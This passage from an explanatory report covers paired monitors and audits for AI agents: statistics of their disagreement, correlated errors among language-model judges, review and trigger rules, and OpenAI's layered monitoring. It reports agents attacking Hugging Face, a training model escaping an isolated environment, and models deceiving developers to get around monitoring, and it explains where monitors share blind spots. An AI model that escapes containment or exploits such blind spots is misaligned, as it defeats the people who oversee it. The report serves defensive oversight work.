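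"Substantially" leaves room for the same kind of judgement as materiality. Two auditors could find identical deviations and reach opposite conclusions, so anyone comparing their reports should look at the deviations before the overall verdicts. The duties Skadden describes concern one audit by one auditor and include no procedure for a second assessment that contradicts the first. Auditing standards might eventually provide one, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI companies as nascent.

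Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens the Illinois requirement to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The comparison concerns the shift from self-reporting to outside verification. It gives no rule for handling conflicting findings and does not make clear whether the European law has one.

Without such a rule, a developer that commissions two audits could publish only the better one. Suppose both audits use 200 separate tasks and the true pass rate is 66%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so always publishing the higher score would overstate the pass rate by almost 2 points on average, even with two honest and competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they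 commission would also let outsiders see the divergence.

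## What disagreement proves and what agreement can hide

When two monitors or audits give opposite verdicts on the same question, at least one is wrong. An outsider can therefore calculate a minimum error rate from their disagreements without knowing the right answers. If two monitors disagree on a share *D* of cases, their error rates add up to at least *D*, and one of them must be wrong on at least *D*/2 of cases.

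Monitors A and B disagree on 1.3% of the 10,000 sessions, so at least one of them is wrong on 0.65% or more, which is at least 65 sessions. That is a lot compared with the number of flags, 150 from A and 100 from B. If A's flags are mostly right, B must be missing a large share of the problems. Suppose 80% of A's flags, or 120, are correct. B shares only 60 of A's flags, so it passed at least 60 sessions with real problems. Even if all 100 of B's own flags are correct, it detected at most 100 of 160 problems, or 62.5%.

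Disagreement puts no upper limit on the errors. Both monitors could be wrong on all 9,870 sessions where they agree.

### Alarms without an answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, extend this reasoning. They require every classifier to reach a minimum accuracy on each kind of case; for monitors, the two kinds are sessions with a problem and sessions without one. Nobody knows how many sessions have a problem, so the method tries every possible number. For each number, it works out the best each monitor could have done, given how many sessions it flagged. If no number lets all the monitors meet the requirement, at least one of them falls short.

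In one illustration, one classifier flags 60 of 100 cases and another flags 20. To pass, each must be right on more than half of the cases with a problem and more than half of those without one. If 60 cases had a problem, the second classifier would fail, because it could have found at most 20 of them. The alarm still must not go off, because both could pass if 39 cases had a problem. The second could then have found 20 of the 39, and the first could have found all 39 and raised 21 false alarms on the other 61 cases.

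More generally, the totals set off this alarm only if the two flag rates differ by more than one minus the required accuracy, so the alarm is weak when flags are rare. A and B flag 1.5% and 1.0% of sessions, so it would sound only for a required accuracy above 99.5%. Using the full table of agreements and disagreements lowers that figure to about 99.1%. Both monitors could still be excellent. If the 60 shared flags were the only real problems, both monitors would have found every problem, and A's 90 extra flags would be a false alarm rate of only 0.9%.

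The alarm is more useful when verdicts are evenly spread. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies it to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two AI-written answers or declare a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the group of researchers who created the benchmark.

| Grader | Preferred answer A | Preferred answer B | Tie |
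|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

They disagreed on 9 comparisons, so one of them was wrong on at least 5 and had an accuracy of at most 80%. The alarm tests a stricter requirement, that each grader must be accurate on every kind of verdict:

1. Choose the required accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Assume an answer key, such as 8 wins for A, 9 for B and 8 ties.
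3. Work out each grader's best possible accuracy. GPT-4 declared only 3 ties, so it could have recognised at most 3 of the 8, or 37.5%, and this key fails.
4. Repeat for all 351 possible keys.
5. Raise the alarm if every key fails.

The answer key most favorable to the graders has 6 wins for A, 15 for B and 4 ties. Under that key, the creators could have been right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4, and GPT-4 on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4. Both would then be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of verdict, and no other key allows a higher minimum. The alarm therefore sounds for any requirement above two-thirds, including 70%. Corrada-Emmanuel says it already sounds at 50%, and a longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at 46%, but neither figure fits the published counts.

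Votes from other human experts provide a check on the result. Each grader differed from the expert majority on at least 10 of the 25 comparisons, twice the minimum that can be inferred from the disagreements. GPT-4 recognised at most one of the seven ties.

The alarm has no false positives if the calculation is right and each question has a correct answer, but some questions may not have one. Human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that an alarm may mean the test itself is at fault. The institutes had the same problem with safety verdicts when their annotators could not agree on whether some tasks were harmful. The alarm also cannot identify which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare it to a smoke detector, which warns of a fire without locating the cause. The alarm does not go off if all the judges fail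 in the same way.

### When both monitors are wrong

Suppose two monitors are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of cases, and both are wrong on a share *p*₁₂. Adding the two error rates counts each shared error twice, so the share of cases on which exactly one monitor is wrong is:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁₂

For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the disagreement rate. Every shared error lowers it, and no disagreement threshold can flag a case where the verdicts match.

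*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities on 82,332 test records for two small classifiers that sorted network traffic into four levels of severity. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compared each record with its five closest matches in the training data.

| | Observed | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|
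| First classifier wrong | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Second classifier wrong | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Both wrong | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Exactly one wrong | 12.2% | 31.4% |

The two classifiers were wrong on the same record about 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. They disagreed on 13.75% of records, slightly more than the 12.2% in the table, because with four levels both can be wrong and still give different answers.

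A system that combined the two classifiers made 17,000 errors, 57.2% of them on records where the classifiers agreed. The most dangerous errors were under-predictions, which rated an attack as less severe than it was. The classifiers agreed on 90.6% of the 1,793 under-predictions, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed those.

McDonnell and colleagues calculated the 90.6% figure after the system had acted on the more severe verdict wherever the classifiers disagreed, which removed 92.8% of the under-predictions among those records. Working backwards, only about 41% of under-predictions would have been on agreed records without that rule. Disagreement therefore flagged more than half of the dangerous errors, and most of the errors that remained after the system acted on it were ones both classifiers had made.

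McDonnell and colleagues also report that strengthening one classifier made disagreement less useful. They enlarged the random forest from 200 to 500 trees, and its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%. Disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.75%, while under-predictions rose from 1.83% to 2.18% of all records. They cut the input features from 37 to 30 at the same time, so the larger forest may not be the only cause. On hospital readmission records, where the features did not change, the same kind of upgrade lowered disagreement only from 45.3% to 45.0%. These small classifiers work on tables of numbers, so the results may not carry over to language models that read agent sessions.

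The formula shows why a fall in disagreement is hard to interpret. Suppose two monitors are each wrong on 10% of cases, including 4% where both are wrong, so they disagree on 12%. An upgrade then corrects all of the first monitor's errors that the second does not share. The first monitor's error rate falls to 4% and disagreement halves to 6%, but both monitors are still wrong on the same 4% of cases. Comparing them no longer reveals any of the first monitor's mistakes, even though it is much more accurate than before.

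### How similar language models' errors are

Two large studies from 2025 found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design.

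Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. Their measure works like kappa, except that it uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. By this measure, models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

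A monitor can also share errors with the system it watches. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Two monitors that resemble the system they watch may therefore overlook the same faults. The evidence is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

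Newer tests have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

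How often two models choose the same wrong option is of little use for monitors that only flag or pass, since two wrong verdicts on the same session always match. What matters there is how often the monitors are wrong on the same sessions. The usual measure is the correlation of their errors:

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This measure is 0 if the monitors' errors are unrelated and 1 if the monitors are wrong on exactly the same cases. It was 0.61 for McDonnell and colleagues' classifiers.

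*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine judges carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. They all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

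Some of these errors may reflect unclear questions, because the annotators were often divided. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, so unclear questions explain only part of the problem.

The most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs about safety, average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

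These figures show that agreement between two strong judges makes a verdict only somewhat more reliable. If each is wrong on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases and they disagree on 6.5%. When they agree, they are wrong about 5.1% of the time, compared with 8% for a single judge. If their errors were independent, that 5.1% would be 0.75%, so assuming independence greatly overstates how much agreement improves reliability.

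### Would dissimilar monitors help?

One remedy is to choose monitors that make different mistakes, but buying them from different companies does not seem to be enough. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Kohli's most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Kim and colleagues did find more similar errors within a company, but sharing a company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

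Changing the instructions has not helped much either. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

Combining strong and weak models does lower the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average of only 0.07 between the leading models and small, openly released ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. But the small models were wrong on about 34% of the pairs, which makes them expensive partners:

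| Pair | Error correlation | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two leading models, each wrong on 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One leading model and one small model | 0.07 | 3.6% | 34.8% |

Using the small model as the partner would cut shared errors by about a quarter, but a team that reviews every disagreement would have more than five times as many to review. The team could instead keep the two leading models and spend the extra reviews on a random sample of the cases where they agree. That would cover 30% of the agreed cases and leave 3.3% of all cases wrong and unreviewed, slightly fewer than with the small model. The calculation uses averages and assumes that reviewers are always right, so the small difference means little. But it does show that a low error correlation is of little use if it comes from a monitor that is often wrong.

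A partner also has to make different errors on the team's own data. When McDonnell and colleagues replaced the nearest-match classifier with a support vector machine, which separates categories with a boundary, the correlation on network traffic fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and under-predictions fell by 0.64 percentage points. On hospital records, the same replacement raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70 and increased under-predictions by 3.1 percentage points. The team could not have predicted from the methods alone which result to expect.

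Giving monitors different information may be more promising than giving them different designs. McDonnell and colleagues link the high correlation to the classifiers' shared features and training data. For AI agents, one monitor could read the transcript while the other reads a log of what changed on the computer. Kohli gave all the judges the same material, as did Hossain and colleagues, so their results do not show how much different information would help.

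Before relying on a pair of monitors, a team should use cases with known answers to estimate how often both are wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 labelled items, and Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting method. Those tests had many errors to count, but a monitoring team mainly needs to know how often both monitors miss a real problem, which it can measure only on sessions that contain one. Suppose A misses 10 of 50 known problems and B misses 12. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 2 or 3 problems. If both miss the same 7, B adds much less protection than its own detection rate suggests.

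The correlation alone can mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on selected pairs to imitate a weakness shared by a subgroup of ten judges. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority verdicts became less accurate.

With three or more judges, a team can also give less weight to those that repeat one another. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that this beat a simple majority vote of three. Kohli had less success with other weighting methods. Excluding one that was too unstable to rely on, the best closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. No weighting can help a pair that agrees on the wrong verdict, because there is no other vote to count.

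### Checking cases where the monitors agree

The other remedy is to have someone review a random sample of agreed cases. If a share *r* of them are wrong, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *r*)

McDonnell and colleagues' classifiers agreed on about 71,000 records. They were wrong on 9,722 of these, including 1,625 dangerous under-predictions. The last row of the table assumes that A and B missed 10 real problems among the 9,810 sessions they both passed.

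| What the checks look for | Share of agreed cases | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any error in the network data | 13.7% | 21 |
| A dangerous under-prediction | 2.3% | 130 |
| A problem that both A and B missed | 0.1% | about 2,540 |

Random checks find shared errors quickly when those errors are common. At ten minutes each, 130 reviews take less than three working days and would have revealed a serious weakness in the network system. For A and B, 2,540 reviews would take over 420 hours and would probably find two or three problems.

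Finding no missed problems in a small sample is only weak evidence that there are few overall. If the team checks 300 of the 9,810 sessions and finds none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1%, or about 98 missed problems. That is more than the 60 sessions that both monitors flagged.

Random checks do allow the team to estimate something that the monitors' verdicts cannot show, which is how many problems each monitor misses. Suppose the team reviews every session that at least one monitor flagged, plus 1,000 of the sessions that both passed:

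| Sessions | Number | Reviewed | Real problems found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Only A flags | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Only B flags | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both pass | 9,810 | 1,000 | 2 | about 20 |

A found 75 of an estimated 105 problems (71%), and B found 55 (52%). These rates depend heavily on the two problems in the last row. The 95% confidence interval for the number of problems both missed is 2 to 71, so A's detection rate could be between 48% and 86%.

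The last row can also be estimated from the other three without the sample, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the monitors' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 7 problems (30 × 10 / 45). When monitors tend to miss the same problems, this estimate is too low and makes both monitors look better than they are.

A team can find more errors with the same effort by choosing which cases to check among those where the monitors agree. In McDonnell and colleagues' system, analysts had to review a record if both classifiers labeled it normal but their probabilities indicated some uncertainty. This rule selected 5,590 records and removed about 395 under-predictions, or one for every 14 reviews, assuming that the analysts were always right. Random checks of records that both classifiers labeled normal would have found about one for every 57 reviews.

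Targeted checks rely on the monitors' uncertainty, so they miss errors that both monitors make with high confidence. They also can't give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. A team should therefore keep part of its budget for random checks. If real problems are too rare for random checks to find enough of them, the team can plant problems, as Mohammadi did in his customer-support sessions, and count how many both monitors miss. This takes far fewer reviews, although planted problems may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

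A human reviewer can make the same mistake as the monitors. If an agent's transcript gives a false but convincing account of what it did, a person who reads only the transcript may also pass the session, and the team will underestimate the number of shared errors. For at least some of the random checks, reviewers should look at evidence that neither monitor had, such as the files the agent changed or the messages it sent.

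## What to do once a difference is flagged

When monitors A and B raise flags or disagree, the team has to decide which sessions to review, what the reviewers do first, and whether the agent keeps working in the meantime.

### Three rules for sending a session to review

The team can review a session when either monitor flags it, only when both do, or when they disagree. The earlier reviews found real problems in 45 of the 60 sessions that both flagged, 30 of the 90 that only A flagged and 10 of the 40 that only B flagged, with about 20 more estimated among the rest. The rules compare as follows:

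| Review a session if | Reviews | Problems found, of about 105 | Problems missed | Reviews that find a problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either monitor flags it | 190 | 85 | 20 | 45% |
| Both flag it | 60 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| They disagree | 130 | 40 | 65 | 31% |

The either-flags rule misses only the problems that both monitors passed. The both-flag rule wastes the least time, but it finds fewer problems than the 75 that monitor A found alone. The disagreement rule finds the fewest problems and needs more than twice as many reviews as the both-flag rule. It skips the 60 sessions that both monitors flagged, which have the strongest evidence against them. It would also get worse as the monitors improved, because two perfect monitors would never disagree and nobody would review anything.

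Disagreement should therefore trigger reviews in addition to the monitors' own alarms, not instead of them. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the either-flags rule, which sends 190 sessions to review (the 150 that A flagged and the 40 that only B flagged). With scores, disagreement can add sessions that neither monitor flagged. Suppose each monitor flags scores of 50 or more. If A gives a session 45 and B gives it 20, neither flags it, but the 25-point gap exceeds the 17.6-point trigger from the earlier example. If they give another session 95 and 93, the gap is only 2 points, but the session still needs a review because both monitors flagged it.

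Reviewing only disagreements can work if the team has another way to handle sessions that both monitors flag, such as stopping them automatically. The team would then stop 15 harmless sessions out of 60 without checking them.

A team that cannot review all 190 sessions should start with those most likely to contain a problem. With time for 100, it could review all 60 that both monitors flagged and 40 of those that only A flagged, and would find about 58 problems. Reviewing 100 at random would find about 45.

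### An order of response

Many disagreements have mundane causes, so it makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. Save the session record and check both monitors' inputs and settings.
2. Re-run both monitors on the saved record.
3. Consult a third monitor or a human reviewer who has not seen the first two verdicts.
4. Decide whether to let the system continue, restrict it or stop it.

The team first confirms that both monitors received the whole session, then compares their software versions, instructions, length limits and raw outputs. If it finds a fault, it should look for other sessions with the same fault, including those where the monitors agreed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration while a system runs. Without those records, the team may be unable to reconstruct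 what each monitor received.

Re-running the monitors shows whether the disagreement persists, which matters because noise alone would produce about 70 of the 130 disagreements by the earlier estimate. But a flag that disappears on a re-run may still be correct. If A flags a certain kind of dangerous session 60% of the time, and the team drops every flag that a single re-run does not repeat, A's detection rate on those sessions falls to 36%. The team should decide the number of re-runs beforehand and use them to diagnose the disagreement, not to clear the session. It should not re-run the agent without isolating it, because the agent might repeat an action such as sending a payment.

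A reviewer who knows that A flagged the session and B passed it may just look for reasons to side with one of them. The government institutes tried to avoid the same risk with their annotators. As with random checks, the reviewer should look at evidence that neither monitor had.

A third monitor is cheaper than a person, but its vote should not automatically settle a disagreement. Of the 90 sessions that only A flagged, 30 contain a real problem. Suppose a third monitor detects 70% of those problems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sessions. A majority vote would then clear 66 sessions, and 9 of them, about one in seven, would contain a real problem. The true share could be higher, since disputed sessions tend to be hard to judge and the third monitor may miss the same kinds of problems as B.

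The team's final decision can fall between carrying on and shutting everything down. For example, the team can remove the agent's network access, require human approval for payments, or stop only the sessions that use a particular tool. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar range for training, where flags inform decisions to continue, modify or pause a run. If one monitor is faulty, the agent may be harmless, but the team has only one working monitor left and may need to restrict the agent until the other is repaired.

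When two audits differ, the auditors can exchange settings and logs, repeat a few tasks, and then ask a third party to test the system without seeing either auditor's scores.

### Which verdict stands in the meantime

An agent can do harm while people are still investigating. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged session contains a real problem, *h* the harm that holding the session would prevent, and *c* the cost of holding a harmless one. Holding it is worthwhile if:

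*h*/*c* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Verdicts | Chance of a real problem | Hold the session if the harm prevented exceeds |
|---|---:|---|
| Both flag | 75% | a third of the cost of a needless hold |
| Only A flags | 33% | 2 times that cost |
| Only B flags | 25% | 3 times that cost |

For an agent that can move money or delete files, a real problem will often do far more than three times as much harm as a delay, so the more severe verdict should stand until somebody has reviewed the session. This would hold all 130 disputed sessions, containing 40 real problems and delaying 90 harmless sessions. If each review takes half an hour, the delays to harmless sessions total 45 hours. For an agent that only drafts summaries for a person to read, the team could reasonably let disputed sessions continue.

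Acting on the more severe verdict is not always safe. Trusting the more alarming sensor would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but switching the software off when the sensors disagreed could have. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a database can also cause damage. And if a single flag stops the service, an outsider who learns how to set off one monitor can stop the service at will. The team should therefore choose a provisional action that it has tested and can reverse.

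OpenAI lets the severe verdict take effect after a delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which seems right for severe alerts. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, so the activity could run for an hour before anyone has to pause it. That may be soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day to prepare, but not to prevent the deletion of a database.

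For the two audits that reported 62% and 70% against a required 65%, the cautious choice is to hold the release until there is more testing. But always taking the lower score would be biased, as would always publishing the higher one.

### Review load at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents gives some idea of how many alerts reach people. In March 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring 99.9% of the agents' traffic, with access to their reasoning and tool calls. Across tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 moderate alerts went to people. People were supposed to review more serious cases within 30 minutes.

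Even if there were only 10 million sessions, 1,000 alerts would be one in 10,000. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person. These figures cover one monitor's alerts, so they don't show how often a pair would disagree. If A and B read 10 million sessions and disagreed on 1.3% of them, reviewing the 130,000 disagreements at the same pace would take one person more than ten years of full-time work. A pair at that scale needs a stricter trigger or automated checks before any case reaches a person.

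A low number of alerts does not show that the monitor caught most problems. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor is also likely to catch. Other systems have done less well by this comparison. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those failures were of a different kind, but they are a good reason to keep a channel for human reports.

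OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The attack began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so no trigger level could have helped at that stage. In August OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

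OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's new detection system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI explain its four layers. First, simple classifiers screen the model's internal activity. They are set to miss less, even if that produces some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Internal coding traffic skips the classifiers and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

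Automated checks between the paired monitors or audits and the human reviewers save reviewers time, but any check can wrongly close a case. If four checks in a row each forward 90% of the real problems they receive, only about 66% of those problems reach a person. A team that adds such checks should measure the detection rate of the whole chain.

The published response times are short. In September a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the real attack breached Hugging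 Face's systems. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

Stopping training delays work far more than reviewing a flagged difference does. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its safeguards, and paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after an incident in September.

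### When most flags are false

Reviewers who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a task while alarms sounded, and varied the share of alarms that were true from 25% to 75%. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to that share, so they ignored most alarms when most were false.

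The effect on A and B could be large. If the share of flags that reviewers properly examine equals the share that usually turn out to be real, and they choose those flags at random, they would find about 38 problems under the either-flags rule, 34 under the both-flag rule and 12 under the disagreement rule. The either-flags rule would find only 4 more problems than the both-flag rule, instead of 40 more. This illustration is pessimistic, because people whose whole job is to review flags would probably do better than volunteers with something else to do.

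Even attentive reviewers miss more when real problems are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

False alarms do not always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision warnings given to American air traffic controllers, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true warnings or responded more slowly. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the warning came. Reviewers of AI agents may likewise cope better with false flags if they can quickly check the evidence themselves.

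Sidhu and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by priority, merging duplicates and sending each alert to the right people. If 50 near-copies of a task trigger the same disagreement, reviewers should receive one case with a note of the other 49. Any rule that suppresses alerts should be open to audit, and it should never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly. A team can also plant a few known problems in the review queue, so that reviewers encounter problems more often and the team can see how many they miss.

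### Learning from reviewed cases

The team learns from reviews which flags were false and can use the results to correct the trigger level. The trigger may be too low if most flags just above it prove harmless and reviewers have more serious work waiting, or too high if random checks find problems just below it.

Flagged cases are a biased sample because they contain no divergences below the trigger. A team that learns only from them will see every false alarm but none of the missed problems, so it will only find reasons to raise the trigger.

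Adding reviewed false alarms to the calibration set does the same thing less visibly. Suppose the team calibrated its trigger on 999 sound comparisons with a 1% false alarm rate, so 9 of them lie above the trigger. It then adds 100 sound comparisons that reviewers cleared after a flag, all of which also lie above the trigger. When the team reapplies the conformal rule, the new trigger is the 11th largest of the 109 values above the old trigger, and the true false alarm rate drops to about 0.1%. With the bell curves from the earlier example, the trigger rises from about 18 points to between 22 and 23, and the detection rate falls from 75% to about 45%, even though the monitors haven't changed.

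When the team recalculates the trigger, it should include the random checks of unflagged sessions and weight them to account for the unflagged sessions it didn't review. If the team reviews every flagged session but only 5% of the others, each unflagged session it reviews must count 20 times.

OpenAI similarly sends its AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its first-layer classifiers do not flag, partly because it is still evaluating whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This can reveal misbehaviour that the classifiers miss and the AI reviewer catches, but not what both miss, so a team with a similar system would need people to check some of the sample.

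Acting on a flag also limits what the team can learn from it. If a safeguard blocks an agent before it finishes, reviewers see only an attempt and have to guess what would have followed. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its monitoring data and adds that its findings depend on which failures the monitors can detect.

The team can mix flagged and unflagged sessions in one queue and hide which is which, so that the first verdicts don't influence reviewers. It should also correct the trigger on a schedule or after a known change in the system, not after each false alarm.

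### What to record in advance

People under pressure can usually find a reason why a particular flag does not count. Writing the rules down beforehand makes that harder, and lets others see whether the team followed them. For A and B, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | A's score minus B's on each session, and each monitor's flag rate |
| Tolerance | Flag rates within 1 percentage point of each other |
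| Trigger level | A gap above 17.6 points |
| Calibration data | The sessions used, their dates and both monitors' versions |
| Review rule | Either monitor flags, or the gap exceeds the trigger |
| Provisional verdict | The more severe one, if the agent can move money or delete files |
| Time limit | Pause after 30 minutes unless reviewers have shown the flag to be false |
| Authority | One named safety officer may lower the trigger, but raising it takes two |

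The last row distinguishes between lowering and raising the trigger because lowering it by mistake wastes review time, whereas raising it by mistake can hide a problem. Someone whose project was paused by a flag should not be able to raise the trigger alone. Any change should apply only to later sessions, and the team should record the old level and the reason for the change.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations document how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and count how many of each occur. They also propose recalibrating at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes, with each decision to recalibrate logged and validated. Monitoring records, under their guidelines, should make tampering detectable. The guidelines come from a workshop paper, are not an official standard, and include no numerical trigger levels. Sidhu and colleagues list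 how to balance sensitivity against alarm fatigue as an open problem. They also examined the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents.

Some incidents have legal reporting deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act's deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on leading AI developers, allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

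A disagreement between monitors does not by itself meet either law's definition of an incident. But California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception could make two monitors disagree if one reads the agent's account of its work and the other reads the system logs. The European Commission's draft report form asks for the date of detection but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not formally define the term. The team should therefore record when each monitor flagged the session and when a reviewer confirmed the problem.
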